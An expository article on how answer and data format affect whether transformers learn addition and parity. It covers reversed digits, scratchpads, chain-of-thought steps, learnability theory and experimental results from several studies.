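# How Task and Data Format Decide Whether a Model Can Learn a Problem

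## What format is, and what it means for a problem to be learnable

A language model is a neural network that continues text by computing a probability for every item that could come next, given the text so far. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a network design described below. The format of a problem is everything about how the problem and its answer are written that can change without changing the problem itself. For addition, changes of format include writing the answer from the last digit to the first, writing out the carries, putting spaces between the digits, and ending the answer with a dollar sign. These changes would hardly trouble a person who can add, but they can determine whether a transformer learns to add at all, because of how transformers read and write text.

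### One token at a time

Text enters the network as tokens. A token may be a single digit, a group of digits, a word or part of a word, depending on how the model's builders chose to split text. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, adds information about its position, and passes the result through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted mix of the numbers at all positions (in models that write text, only its own and earlier ones), and then a small network processes each position separately. At the last position, the top layer gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities.

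That is one forward pass, and it yields one token. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe how a program generates text by repeatedly picking a token according to the probabilities, appending it to the text, and running the network again on the longer text.

A model uses the same number of layers to predict a comma as to predict the leading digit of a fifty-digit sum. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom layer only as a written token. So if a calculation takes more successive steps than the layers can perform in one pass, the model has to write some of them out.

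Training scores the prediction of each token separately. If the model gave the correct next token probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower the average penalty. During training, the model always gets the correct preceding tokens as input, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. For 128+367=495, training scores the 4 given "128+367=", then the 9 given "128+367=4", then the 5 given "128+367=49". The model is therefore trained on addition only as a series of next-token problems, and the format determines what those problems are.

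In use, a model predicts each token from its own earlier output, including any errors, rather than from the correct preceding tokens. Arithmetic tests usually score by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if every token is right. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that if each token goes wrong with probability ε, an answer of L tokens is right with probability of about (1−ε)^L. At one error per hundred tokens, a three-digit answer is right 97 percent of the time and a 200-token answer only 13 percent. They also point out that the formula assumes training has produced a good next-token predictor, which it may not have.

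### The same sum in four formats

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, compared four ways of writing addition. Slightly tidied, and with the last one condensed, their versions of 128+367 look like this:

```
Plain
  128+367=495

Reversed
  $128+367=594$

Short scratchpad
  128+367
  A->5, C->1
  A->9, C->0
  A->4, C->0.
  495

Detailed scratchpad
  128+367
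  [1,2,8] has 3 digits. [3,6,7] has 3 digits.
  units: 8+7+0=15, write 5, carry 1
  tens: 2+6+1=9, write 9, carry 0
  hundreds: 1+3+0=4, write 4, carry 0
  4 9 5
```

A scratchpad is a set of intermediate steps before the final answer, usually called chain of thought when a large language model writes them. In the short version, A stands for an answer digit and C for the carry. The detailed version also repeats the digits not yet added and the answer so far at every step.

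In the plain format the first answer token is the 4, and getting it right takes more than adding 1 and 3, because there might be a carry from the tens. There is none in this sum, because 2+6 is 8 and a carry from the units would only make it 9. If the second number were 377, though, the units could change the first digit of the answer, since 128+377 is 505 but 121+377 is 498. Lee and colleagues prove the general point by taking a number made entirely of nines and adding a number that is all zeros except perhaps for a single 1. If the 1 is there, in any place, the sum has an extra digit; otherwise it is still all nines. Any method that writes the highest digit first must therefore take account of every digit of both numbers, and a transformer has to do this in the forward pass that produces the first token.

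The reversed format starts with the 5, which depends on 8 and 7 and nothing else. The next digit needs 2, 6 and the carry. The carry appears nowhere in the text, but the 8, the 7 and the 5 already there determine it. Each digit is thus a small local calculation, which is the short explanation of why reversed answers tend to be easier to learn. (The reversed format of Lee and colleagues also puts a dollar sign at each end, so it differs from their plain format in two respects.)

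With the short scratchpad, the model first writes the letter A, which is the same for every sum and requires no arithmetic. The first token that requires arithmetic is again the 5, from 8+7, but this time the model also writes down the carry. When it begins the final answer, it can copy the leading 4 from the line above.

The detailed scratchpad delays the arithmetic further. Its first informative token is the 1 of [1,2,8], which the model copies from the question. The model then counts the digits, and it first adds at the 15 in 8+7+0=15, immediately after the three numbers to be added. Each step is small, but there are many of them. With one token per character, a three-digit sum in Lee and colleagues' work takes 13 tokens on average in the plain format, 15 in the reversed format, 64 with the short scratchpad and 281 with the detailed one.

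### What "the model cannot do it" can mean

Someone who says that a model cannot add may mean that no setting of its weights would let it add, that such weights exist but training does not find them, or that the trained model can add but the test did not elicit this ability. These problems have very different remedies, so separate terms for them are useful.

A problem is expressible for a given network if some setting of the weights solves it. The standard example in this literature is parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits holds an odd or even number of ones. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves that no single-layer transformer computes parity at every input length. The proof counts, for each string, the positions at which flipping one bit would change the answer. For parity, the count is n for every string of n bits. For any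 function that one layer can compute, the average count grows no faster than about √n, up to logarithmic factors, so one layer cannot compute parity once the strings are long enough.

That theorem depends on the condition "at every input length". A large enough single layer could handle all strings of ten bits by averaging the bits to get the number of ones and storing which numbers are odd. Adding layers also removes the obstacle. Two layers are enough under somewhat artificial assumptions, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues construct a four-layer transformer that doesn't need them.

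Another way to prove that a problem is expressible is to write the weights directly. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a compiler that translates small programs into transformer weights. In its parity program, each position starts with its own bit. At every layer, the next position combines its left neighbor's running parity with its own bit, so the answer for N bits reaches the last position after N−1 layers. Whether a problem is expressible depends on the kind of network, and this program needs one that can reuse the same layer as often as the input requires, which most language models do not do.

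A problem is learnable if ordinary training on a feasible amount of data finds weights that solve it. Parity is again the standard example of a problem that is not learnable in this sense. Weights that solve it exist for transformers with enough layers, but training persistently fails to find them. Hahn and Rofin (2024) offer an explanation in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* They prove that if a transformer computes parity on long strings, a tiny random change to its weights turns it into a substantially different function. Training changes the weights in small steps that follow the slope of the penalty, and it has trouble finding such a solution because the penalty is low only in a very small region around it.

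Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study how much of the weight space such functions take up. Parity takes up a region of zero volume, which a random starting point will almost surely miss. They describe this as an initial step, since volume doesn't describe the path that training takes. The theory also seems to rule out too much. For long enough inputs, it excludes the function that returns the first bit of the string, which Hahn and Rofin list among the functions that transformers learn well. So a proof that a problem is unlearnable may apply only to inputs far longer than anyone will use, and learnability at practical lengths has to be tested by training a model.

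Format can determine whether a model learns a problem, even when the network stays the same. If the data includes the running parity after each bit (1, 1, 0, 1 for 1011), each prediction depends on at most two bits, the previous parity and the current input bit. This makes the next-token predictions much easier without changing the problem itself.

A trained model may also have a skill and not show it. Suppose a chatbot gets the sum of two twenty-digit numbers wrong when told to reply with the answer only, and right when told to work column by column. Its weights are the same both times, so it can add, though it may well be unable to do so without writing the steps. Getting a trained model to show a capability it already has is called elicitation. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists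 methods such as better prompts, tools like a Python interpreter, and choosing the best of several attempts. Light further training is another method, but it changes the weights and so may teach the skill instead of revealing it.

*Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) notes that a prompt can prove a model has a capability by eliciting it, but that a failed prompt doesn't prove the capability is absent, because another prompt might succeed.

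### What the model started from, and what the test contains

Training from scratch starts with random weights. Lee and colleagues train their main model this way. It has six layers and 10.6 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards, and in most of their experiments it is trained only on arithmetic. If such a model learns sums in one format and fails in another, with everything else equal, the format is responsible. The alternative is to further train a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. People write sums with the highest digit first, so a pretrained model has already learned that convention. This may offset the advantage of a format that is easier in principle, so a finding about small models trained from scratch does not automatically hold for large pretrained ones. Prompting changes only the text that the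 network receives, not the weights.

The easiest test uses new problems of the same kind as the training problems, such as three-digit sums that were not in the training set. A harder test uses longer problems. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) defines length generalization as the ability of a model trained on shorter sequences to maintain its performance on much longer ones. Researchers mostly study it in transformers trained from scratch on tasks like addition, but *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a practical reason to care about it, which is that long documents, conversations, code and chains of thought can all exceed the lengths in a model's training data.

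Perfect scores on short problems are weak evidence that a model can solve longer ones. Shaw and colleagues prove, for their compiled programs, that if the training examples never use some part of a program, some of the weights can change without affecting any prediction on those examples. Similarly, a model trained only on three-digit sums may have weights for the fourth digit that training did not push toward correct values.

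Problems can also get harder without getting longer. In 555+445, the carry from the units passes through every column, and a run of columns like this is called a carry chain. A column passes on a carry, rather than producing its own, only when its two digits add up to 9, which happens one time in ten with random digits. Long chains are therefore rare in random sums, so a model could get nearly all of a random test right while failing on almost every long chain.

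This leaves two practical questions. The first is how to write a problem in the training data so that a model learns to solve it, preferably by a method that also works on longer cases. The second is whether a trained model's wrong answer comes from a limit of the network, training that failed to find a solution, or a test format that hid a skill the model has.

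## Choosing the order in which the answer is written

The sum 499+500 is 999, but 499+501 is 1000. In the plain format, the first token of the answer is therefore 9 or 1, depending on the last digit of the question. In the reversed format, the two answers are written 999 and 0001, and the first token depends only on the units digits, where 9+0 gives 9 and 9+1 gives 0 with a carry.

Lee and colleagues present two lemmas. The first is that a plain answer depends on every digit of the question from its first token on. The second is that an algorithm (ordinary column addition) can output the digits of A+B from lowest to highest using only three things at each position: the digit of A, the digit of B, and the carry from the previous position.

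The lemmas concern algorithms in general, not transformers or training. A transformer can attend to every digit of the question in either format, but the format changes how much it has to compute in the forward pass that produces the first token.

### How far ahead a plain answer has to look

A model adding random numbers usually needs only nearby columns to work out a carry. A column passes on a carry from further right only when its digits add up to 9, so the model needs digits beyond the neighboring column in one case out of ten, and beyond the next column in one out of a hundred.

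So a model can get most plain sums right with a shortcut. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found signs of one in Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, pretrained models from 2023 and 2024. In their example, 147+255=402, the first digit is 1+2 plus any carry from the tens. The tens digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units, 7+5. They calculate that a model that looks only one column ahead, and guesses when that column doesn't determine the carry, gets the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time. Gemma got it right 97.1 percent of the time and Mistral 94.6 percent. With four numbers in the sum, the carry can be as large as 3 and the next column fails to determine it more often, so the calculated figure drops to 87.8 percent. (The calculation treats all possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, the calculated figures would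 be 95 and 85 percent.) Gemma and Mistral also made the errors expected from this shortcut, often getting the first digit wrong when the tens added up to 9 and rarely otherwise.

Training never directly scores this looking ahead. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained four-layer models from scratch on three-digit sums, some with all numbers in the usual order and some with all numbers reversed, including the operands. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict answer digits from the network's internal activations at the equals sign, just before the answer begins. In the models trained on reversed numbers, the probes got the second answer digit right 11 percent of the time, which is about chance. They got it right 29 percent of the time in the plain-order models, and 69 percent in a version that read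 each operand as a single token.

In both orders, the penalty on the first token depends only on the first digit. But in the plain order, the model needs some information about the second digit to get the first one right, so it learns to compute some of it early. Baeumel and colleagues point out that the model learns this only as a by-product, and that training doesn't require it to learn this fully. The plain-order models still reached high accuracy on three-digit sums, so the format makes addition harder to learn but not impossible.

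### Two-number sums learned from scratch

Lee and colleagues trained their 10.6-million-weight model to add two numbers of up to three digits and varied the number of training examples. In the plain format, accuracy on new sums leveled off slightly above 85 percent, even with 10,000 examples. In the reversed format, the model could hardly add with 1,000 examples, but its accuracy jumped at around 2,500 and was close to perfect with 4,000.

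Lee and colleagues balanced these examples by number of digits and number of carries instead of drawing them at random from all possible sums. In a random draw, only about one sum in 10,000 adds two one-digit numbers, and sums with one or two carries are more common than sums with none or three. The balanced set of 10,000 contains all 100 sums of one-digit numbers, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with about 2,500 examples each for zero, one, two and three carries. Balancing raised accuracy in every case. With random draws, the model did rather badly even on two-digit sums, presumably because it had seen so few of them.

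The dollar signs, which only the reversed examples have, may explain part of the gap between the formats. Lee and colleagues first found that padding the numbers with zeros to a fixed length helped both formats, then that a dollar sign could replace the padding. Bachmann and Nagarajan compared the formats more cleanly, using three-digit sums with zero-padding in every format, and reversed answers still took the least training.

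They also trained a model on the plain order with the correct earlier digits replaced by dollar signs, so the model had to predict the whole answer from the question. This was faster than ordinary training on the plain order and slightly slower than reversal. They take this as a hint that, under teacher forcing, a model learns to rely on the answer digits it is shown instead of learning to add.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this. They gave trained models a question with the first two digits of the answer already filled in incorrectly, then checked the third digit the models wrote. In the reversed format, this is the hundreds digit. The model got it right 81 percent of the time and was never off by more than one, as you would expect if it adds the two hundreds digits correctly but sometimes gets the carry wrong.

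In the plain format, the third digit is the units digit, which is the easiest because it depends only on the two units digits in the question. Yet when the two answer digits before it were random and wrong, the plain model got it right only half the time. The model had therefore learned to make the units digit depend on earlier answer digits that have no bearing on it. When only the second digit was wrong, and only by one, the plain model got the third digit right 99.85 percent of the time and the reversed model 90 percent.

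The reversed model's rule was also easier to extend. When Lee and colleagues took models trained on three-digit sums and trained them further on four-digit sums alone, the plain model completely lost its ability to do shorter sums, while the reversed model kept some of it.

### Addition as a table with missing entries

Why does the reversed format go from failure to near perfection so abruptly? Lee and colleagues compare learning addition to a known mathematical problem, low-rank matrix completion. Take a table with i+j in row i and column j. The training examples reveal some of the entries, and learning to add means filling in the rest. This table has rank two, because it is the sum of two very simple tables, one with i all along row i and one with j all the way down column j:

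M = N1ᵀ + 1Nᵀ

Here N is the column of numbers from 1 to n and **1** is a column of n ones. An n-by-n table of rank two has n² entries, but about 4n numbers are enough to describe it. Algorithms can therefore complete it from a random sample whose size grows roughly in proportion to n. They also show a sudden jump, because they fail with somewhat fewer entries and almost always succeed with somewhat more.

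For two-digit addition, where n is 100, Lee and colleagues gave a completion algorithm and their transformer the same randomly drawn entries. Both became nearly perfect with about 1,500 of the 10,000 entries.

The resemblance is limited, though. No completion algorithm can fill in a row with no known entries, since nothing distinguishes that row from any other. So Lee and colleagues removed 500 of the 1,000 possible numbers from the training data, which empties half the rows and columns. The reversed model still got 100 percent on sums with the missing numbers. It had evidently learned something about digits, whereas the completion algorithm uses 499 and 500 only as row labels.

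Removing a digit from one position did more harm. A reversed model that had never seen a 5 in the units place got 66 percent on sums with a 5 there, while a plain model with the same gap in its training got 77 percent. The reversed model had seen plenty of fives in other columns, but what it learned there only partly carried over.

The analogy also doesn't account for the effect of format. The table is the same whichever end of the answer is written first, so its rank can't explain why the plain model got stuck at 85 percent on three-digit sums and the reversed model didn't.

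### Searching for a good order

People could choose the reversed format because they already knew how to add. In *Discovering Learning-Friendly Generation Orders for Sequential Computation*, Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2025) ask whether a program can find a good order when nobody has worked out the problem's structure.

They made up six test problems in which the input is a list of numbers x₁, x₂, and so on. The first answer value y₁ equals x₁, and each later value yᵢ depends on xᵢ and the previous answer value, yᵢ₋₁. In the ReLU problem, the answer is a running total that can't fall below zero, so the input 4, −7, −7, −3, 8, 1 gives 4, 0, 0, 0, 8, 9. They trained six-layer transformers from scratch on 100,000 examples, with the answer values written either in the order of calculation or from last to first. (For addition, the order of calculation is the reversed format.) The table gives the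 percentage of entirely correct answers at length 20; "mod 19" means the remainder after division by 19.

| Problem | How yᵢ is calculated | Order of calculation | Back to front |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | xᵢ + yᵢ₋₁, or 0 if that is negative | 99.6 | 5.6 |
| Square | (xᵢ² + yᵢ₋₁²) mod 19 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Triangle | a zigzag function of xᵢ + yᵢ₋₁ | 100 | 0.2 |
| MLP | a small fixed neural network applied to xᵢ and yᵢ₋₁ | 100 | 9.4 |
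| Sine | a rounded sine of xᵢ + yᵢ₋₁, mod 32 | 100 | 6.2 |
| Cubic | (yᵢ₋₁³ + xᵢ) mod 19 | 100 | 1.6 |

The gap is much wider than for addition because these calculations can't be undone. In the ReLU example, a 0 in the answer could have come from many different previous totals. A model that writes the last value first therefore gets little help from it in finding the one before, and has to recalculate that value from the beginning of the list. Writing the values in the order of calculation takes one step per value, or about L steps for L values. Writing them back to front takes about i steps for the value at position i, or about L²/2 in total, and the model has to do all the steps for each value in a single forward pass.

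The search rests on the observation that networks tend to learn easy patterns first. If an order is easy to learn, the penalty on examples in that order should fall early in training, long before the model is any good. Sato and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take a set of candidate orders and write out the training set in every one of them.
2. Train one small transformer on the whole mixture, for only 800 to 1,600 steps.
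3. Measure the average penalty on fresh examples for each order separately, and rank the orders by it.
4. Cut the best orders into blocks, rearrange the blocks in every possible way, also turn each result back to front, and rank these new candidates with another short run. Repeat with more blocks, up to six or seven.
5. For short sequences, also try every arrangement of the values inside small blocks.
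6. Train a larger model from scratch on the winning order.

A single short run can rank about 10,000 orders. Training the order together with the model's weights is more direct, but it failed. It requires blended orders, in which each position holds a mixture of several answer values, and these mixtures let the model see the tokens it was supposed to predict.

Starting from random orders, the search found the right order at length 13, out of more than six billion possibilities, only for the ReLU problem. At length 10, it also succeeded on Square and Triangle. To get further, Sato and colleagues started from structured candidates. The most useful kind shuffled blocks of five values but kept the correct order inside each block, so much of the answer was already given. The search then succeeded on all six problems at length 20, but only on ReLU and MLP at length 40. It also recovered the units-first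 order for multiplication.

An order can follow the direction of calculation and still be bad. Sato and colleagues also tested systems of several variables that influence each other after a delay, where many valid orders place each value after everything it depends on. In one system, two valid orders had a success rate of 100 percent and two others had 0. The early penalty wasn't always a reliable guide either. When they used it to choose among five hand-made orders for each of six systems, the choice was good for five systems, but for the sixth it had a success rate of 1.4 percent when another order would have given 64.5. Searching beyond the hand-made orders produced a better one for that system (76 percent), but for the system with the 100-and-0 split, the search returned orders that scored 0.

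### Four-number sums, where the plain format was faster

The evidence so far favors writing the answer in the order of calculation, but Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Shattered Compositionality*. They trained a model of the same design and size as Lee and colleagues' on a million sums of four numbers, such as 349+102+382+907=1740, with the numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 999. The model converged faster with the plain format than when the answer was written in the order of calculation. In both formats, it learned the thousands digit first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units.

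That can happen even in the reversed format, where the units digit comes first and depends on only four digits of the question, because a model needn't learn the digits in the order it writes them. The training loss covers every position of every example from the start, so the model can get better at the last token while it is still guessing the first.

Zhao and colleagues explain the learning order with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another:

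I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values of X and Y, and it is zero exactly when X and Y are independent. When four numbers are added, a single hundreds digit in the question carries some information about the thousands digit of the answer, since a large hundreds digit makes a large total more likely. Zhao and colleagues prove that no single digit of the question carries any information about any other answer digit, because the random digits of the other numbers cancel its effect.

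This changes once the carry out of a column is fixed. Suppose one digit of a column in a two-number sum is 7. If the other digit is random, the answer digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the 7 alone doesn't help predict it. But if the column produces a carry, the other digit must be at least 3 (ignoring any carry from the right), so the 7 narrows the answer digit to between 0 and 6. On this account, the model first learns the thousands digit, which has a direct signal. To predict it well, the model has to represent the carry out of the hundreds column, and that carry makes the individual hundreds digits useful. The same process then repeats in each column to the right, down to the units.

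To check this, Zhao and colleagues calculated the same quantities from the model's predictions during training. Each sharp fall in the penalty came when the quantity for another digit reached its level in the data. This fits the account, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that the model represents carries internally.

Zhao and colleagues found stronger evidence by replacing the thousands digit of every reversed answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. After hundreds of thousands of training steps, the model still got the other three digits wrong about 90 percent of the time, no better than guessing. The reversed format puts the thousands digit last, so the model predicts the other digits before it sees the random one, and the damage must come from what the weights fail to learn. To test whether the random targets had simply disrupted training, they also trained a model on correct answers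 without penalizing errors on the thousands digit. The error on the other three digits again stayed at about 90 percent.

The dependence is weaker for the lower digits. The model still learned the units when the tens digits were random. In the plain format, it still learned the tens and units when the hundreds digits were random, but took about five times as long.

The top-down order held up under most variations: other arrangements of the answer digits, reversed operands, models of up to 100 million weights, and further training of Pythia-1B, an open pretrained model with a billion weights. With two other common ways of encoding position, the reversed-format model hadn't learned the units digit, which that format should make easiest, even after two million steps.

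### When reversal helps

The network can't explain why the two groups disagree, since they used nearly identical ones. Other parts of the set-up differ a great deal:

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in each sum | two | four |
| Sampling | balanced by length and carries | uniform from 0 to 999 |
| Training examples | up to 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Possible sums | about a million | about a trillion |
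| Main measure | accuracy for a given number of examples | error on each digit during training |
| Better format | reversed | plain |

To some extent they measured different things. A format can need fewer examples and still take more training steps when examples are plentiful.

The number of operands probably matters too. With two numbers, the units digit of the answer depends on one of 100 pairs of digits, and a small model can learn that table easily. With four numbers there are 10,000 combinations, and changing any one of the digits by one always changes the units digit of the answer, which is the same property that makes parity hard to learn. Reversing the answer turns a sum into local steps, but this helps only if the model can learn the local step. In the plain format, the answer to a four-number sum begins with a digit that the model can at least estimate.

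Balanced sampling may also favor reversal, because it includes every sum of two one-digit numbers, which lets the model practice the units column more or less by itself. Sums of only one-digit numbers almost never occur when four numbers are drawn uniformly. But balancing can't be essential, because Lee and colleagues drew two-digit sums uniformly in the matrix comparison and the model still learned them. Zhao and colleagues also trained on two-number sums and again saw the model learn the high digits first in both formats. So the number of operands doesn't explain the learning order, though it may explain which format is faster. Settling that would take an experiment that changes one of these conditions at a time.

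Reversal should therefore help most when a model starts from random weights, examples are scarce, and each answer token is easy to compute from a few input tokens and the answer so far. It should also help more when the chains of dependence are longer. In the recurrences of Sato and colleagues, the chains can run through the whole list, and whether the model succeeds or fails depends on the order. In two-number addition, long carry chains are rare, so the order matters less.

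There is also some doubt about why reversal helps. *Number Cookbook* (2024) trained models from scratch on whole-number and decimal addition and found that reversing the numbers, padding them with zeros, and doing both all beat the plain format by similar amounts. It concludes that reversal mainly helps a model line up digits of the same place value, and that making the calculation easier is a minor effect. But those tests used sums longer than the ones in training. When Bachmann and Nagarajan padded all their numbers and tested at the trained length, reversal still had an advantage, so the easier calculation seems to help there.

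Reversing the answer's digits can hurt a model that has already learned to write numbers the usual way. When Lee and colleagues further trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, the reversed format gave worse results than the plain one. Similarly, their small models, which had no training on web text, learned four-digit sums fastest in the format used to train them on three-digit sums. *Number Cookbook* reports that changing the number format during further training of Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, substantially reduced its performance.

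Reversal also adds a step, because the model must then put the answer back in the usual order for the reader. *RevOrder* (2024) describes a pretrained model with seven billion weights that was further trained on school word problems to write the results of its arithmetic in reverse. In one example, the model calculated the reversed result correctly but failed to turn it around.

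## Adding intermediate steps to the training data

Reversing an answer helps only when the answer has more than one token. The answer to a parity problem is a single token that depends on every bit of the question. To make that token easier to predict, the training data has to include something besides questions and answers, such as intermediate steps.

The usual remedy is a scratchpad of running parities. For the string 110101 it looks like this:

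| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running parity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A running parity is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. To write the fourth running parity, the model compares the previous one, 0, with the fourth bit, 1. They differ, so it writes 1. The last running parity is the answer for the whole string, which is 0 here because the string has four ones.

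The scratchpad replaces one prediction that depends on all six bits with six small ones. A string of 500 bits takes 500 predictions, but each still depends on at most two tokens. (The model does have to find the right bit each time, which becomes a problem on strings longer than those in training.)

Writing out the intermediate steps avoids the difficulty that Hahn and Rofin identified, which is that only a very small region of weights solves parity on long strings. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that the solution is far less sensitive to small changes in the weights when the model writes out the steps. Teacher forcing also helps because training supplies the correct earlier parities, so the model can learn to write the sixth parity while it is still getting the fifth wrong.

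In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) found that small transformers trained on parity without steps fail to fit even their training data, so a shortage of examples isn't the main problem. When the steps are included, training can find weights that fit the data. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent, the standard training method, leads a single-layer transformer to solve parity when it is trained with steps. Without them, one layer can't solve parity at every length.

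### Why the final answer alone teaches so little

Much of the theory concerns a harder version of parity, in which only some of the bits count and the model has to find out which. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, studied strings of d bits in which a hidden half determines the answer. Their intermediate steps combine the hidden bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. For an eight-bit string whose hidden bits are 2, 3, 5 and 8, the steps are the parity of bits 2 and 3, the parity of bits 5 and 8, and the parity of those two results.

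They proved that the number of gradient updates a neural network needs grows exponentially with d if training scores only the final answer, but only polynomially if training also scores the partial results. The polynomial result is for a recurrent network, an older design that reads one token at a time.

The exponential arises because knowing the parity of one candidate set of bits reveals nothing about the parity of another. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, the parity of a set is the product of its bits. When the parities of two different sets are multiplied, the bits in both sets cancel, and the product of the remaining bits is +1 on exactly half of all strings and −1 on the other half. The two parities therefore agree on exactly half of all strings, so partly learning the wrong set doesn't improve a model's accuracy.

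The gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, is an average over the training examples. It can lead to the hidden set only if it would be different for a different set. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, cite a bound on how much it can differ:

Var(gradient) ≤ F² / |H|

Here |H| is the number of candidate sets, and F is an upper limit on how fast the model's output changes with its weights. If 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ candidate sets. The gradient then typically varies from one set to another by less than a billionth of F, and small errors in the calculation can hide the difference.

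Supervising the partial results makes the search smaller. To learn the parity of bits 2 and 3, a model has to find one of only 2,016 possible pairs among 64 bits. The function is also simple. If s is the number of ones in the pair, then 1 − 4s + 2s² is 1 when the two bits are equal and −1 when they differ. In the theorem that Wies and colleagues use, the resources needed for learning grow exponentially with the number of tokens that each step depends on, but only polynomially with the number of steps. Supervising the steps reduces the number of tokens each prediction depends on from d/2 to two.

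More steps also mean more chances for error, but Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates.

Kim and Suzuki extended the positive result to a one-layer transformer, which learns the hidden set in a single gradient update when given somewhat more than d² examples with correct partial results. A partial result multiplied by the two values it came from is always 1, while its product with any other two values averages nearly zero, so the first gradient picks out the right positions. Their network is heavily simplified, though. Its attention depends only on position, and a fixed function turns the average of two values into their parity, so training only has to find which positions to combine.

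They also trained this network in small steps on 100,000 strings of 64 bits. With 32 hidden bits, the results were:

| What training scored | What each step built on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | the model's own partial results | learned nothing |
| Every step | the model's own partial results | learned some steps, but the answer stayed at chance |
| Every step | the correct partial results | solved |
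| Every step | the model's own partial results, with later steps blanked out until earlier ones worked | solved |

The second row shows that scoring the steps isn't always enough. The last step can't be better than a guess until every earlier step is right, and errors in those steps disrupt the training of the later ones. Teacher forcing and the blanking both prevent this.

Larger transformers have the same trouble. Wies and colleagues trained a model the size of BERT-base, a Google language model from 2018, on the hidden-half problem. It had learned nothing after more than two million training steps on 32-bit strings without partial results, but it learned the problem easily when the training data included them.

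The negative theorem covers only gradient descent on all the data at once. Wies and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold for training on a few examples at a time from specially constructed starting weights. The examples contain enough information to identify the hidden set, and the obstacle is extracting it through ordinary training. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving systems of linear equations, finds the set from roughly d examples.

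Wies and colleagues prove that a network can learn any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided that the training data contains every step of a suitable calculation. However, whoever prepares the data must already know how to solve the problem.

### How much of the scratchpad a model can skip

Writing the running parity after every bit makes the scratchpad as long as the question. Amiri and colleagues prove that the scratchpad must grow in proportion to the question in a simplified transformer, where each attention head looks at exactly one position instead of averaging over many. In such a network, setting a fraction of the input bits to well-chosen values can limit where the attention heads look, so that every number the network computes depends on only a few of the remaining bits. If the scratchpad is short compared with the question, setting a few more bits then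 determines every token in it, including the answer, while other bits are still free. But changing any free bit changes the parity, so the fixed answer must be wrong for some inputs.

Real attention does average, and some weights compute parity without a scratchpad, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to real transformers. Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits with only every k-th running parity in the scratchpad. The models succeeded up to a k of about three, where each written parity depends on the previous one and three new bits.

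They also replaced the running parities with filler dots, which give the model extra forward passes before it answers but contain no information. The dots helped much less, even when they far outnumbered the bits.

### What scratchpads for addition cost

Small models can learn addition from reversed answers without a scratchpad. Lee and colleagues tested whether adding intermediate steps reduces the amount of training data needed, again with three-digit sums and their small model trained from scratch. The table combines the number of examples the model needed for perfect accuracy with the length of each example in tokens.

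| Format | Examples needed | Tokens per example | Training tokens in total | Tokens the model writes per sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | not reached with 10,000 | 13 | more than 130,000 | 5 |
| Reversed | more than 4,000 | 15 | more than 60,000 | 6 |
| Short scratchpad | 2,000 | 64 | 128,000 | 41 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 1,000 | 281 | 281,000 | 258 |

The detailed scratchpad needs the fewest training examples, but the reversed format needs the fewest training tokens. The reversed format would use more tokens than the short scratchpad only if it needed more than about 8,500 examples. The detailed scratchpad also takes more computation after training, because the model writes 43 times as many tokens per sum as in the reversed format. It makes sense when examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful.

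When Lee and colleagues moved their models from three-digit to four-digit sums, only the detailed scratchpad format let the model learn the longer sums and stay accurate on all the shorter ones. In this format, an extra digit adds just one more step like those the model was already trained on.

Lee and colleagues used 1,000 examples in each format to test how intermediate steps work in GPT-3, which had already been trained on a great deal of ordinary arithmetic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest version, Davinci, and the smallest, Ada.

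| Model and problem | Plain | Reversed | Short scratchpad | Detailed scratchpad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci, addition | 34 | 80.9 | 88.7 | 99.5 |
| Davinci, subtraction | 84.8 | 66.0 | 15.4 | 99.5 |
| Ada, addition | 0.3 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 99.8 |
| Ada, subtraction | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 81.5 |

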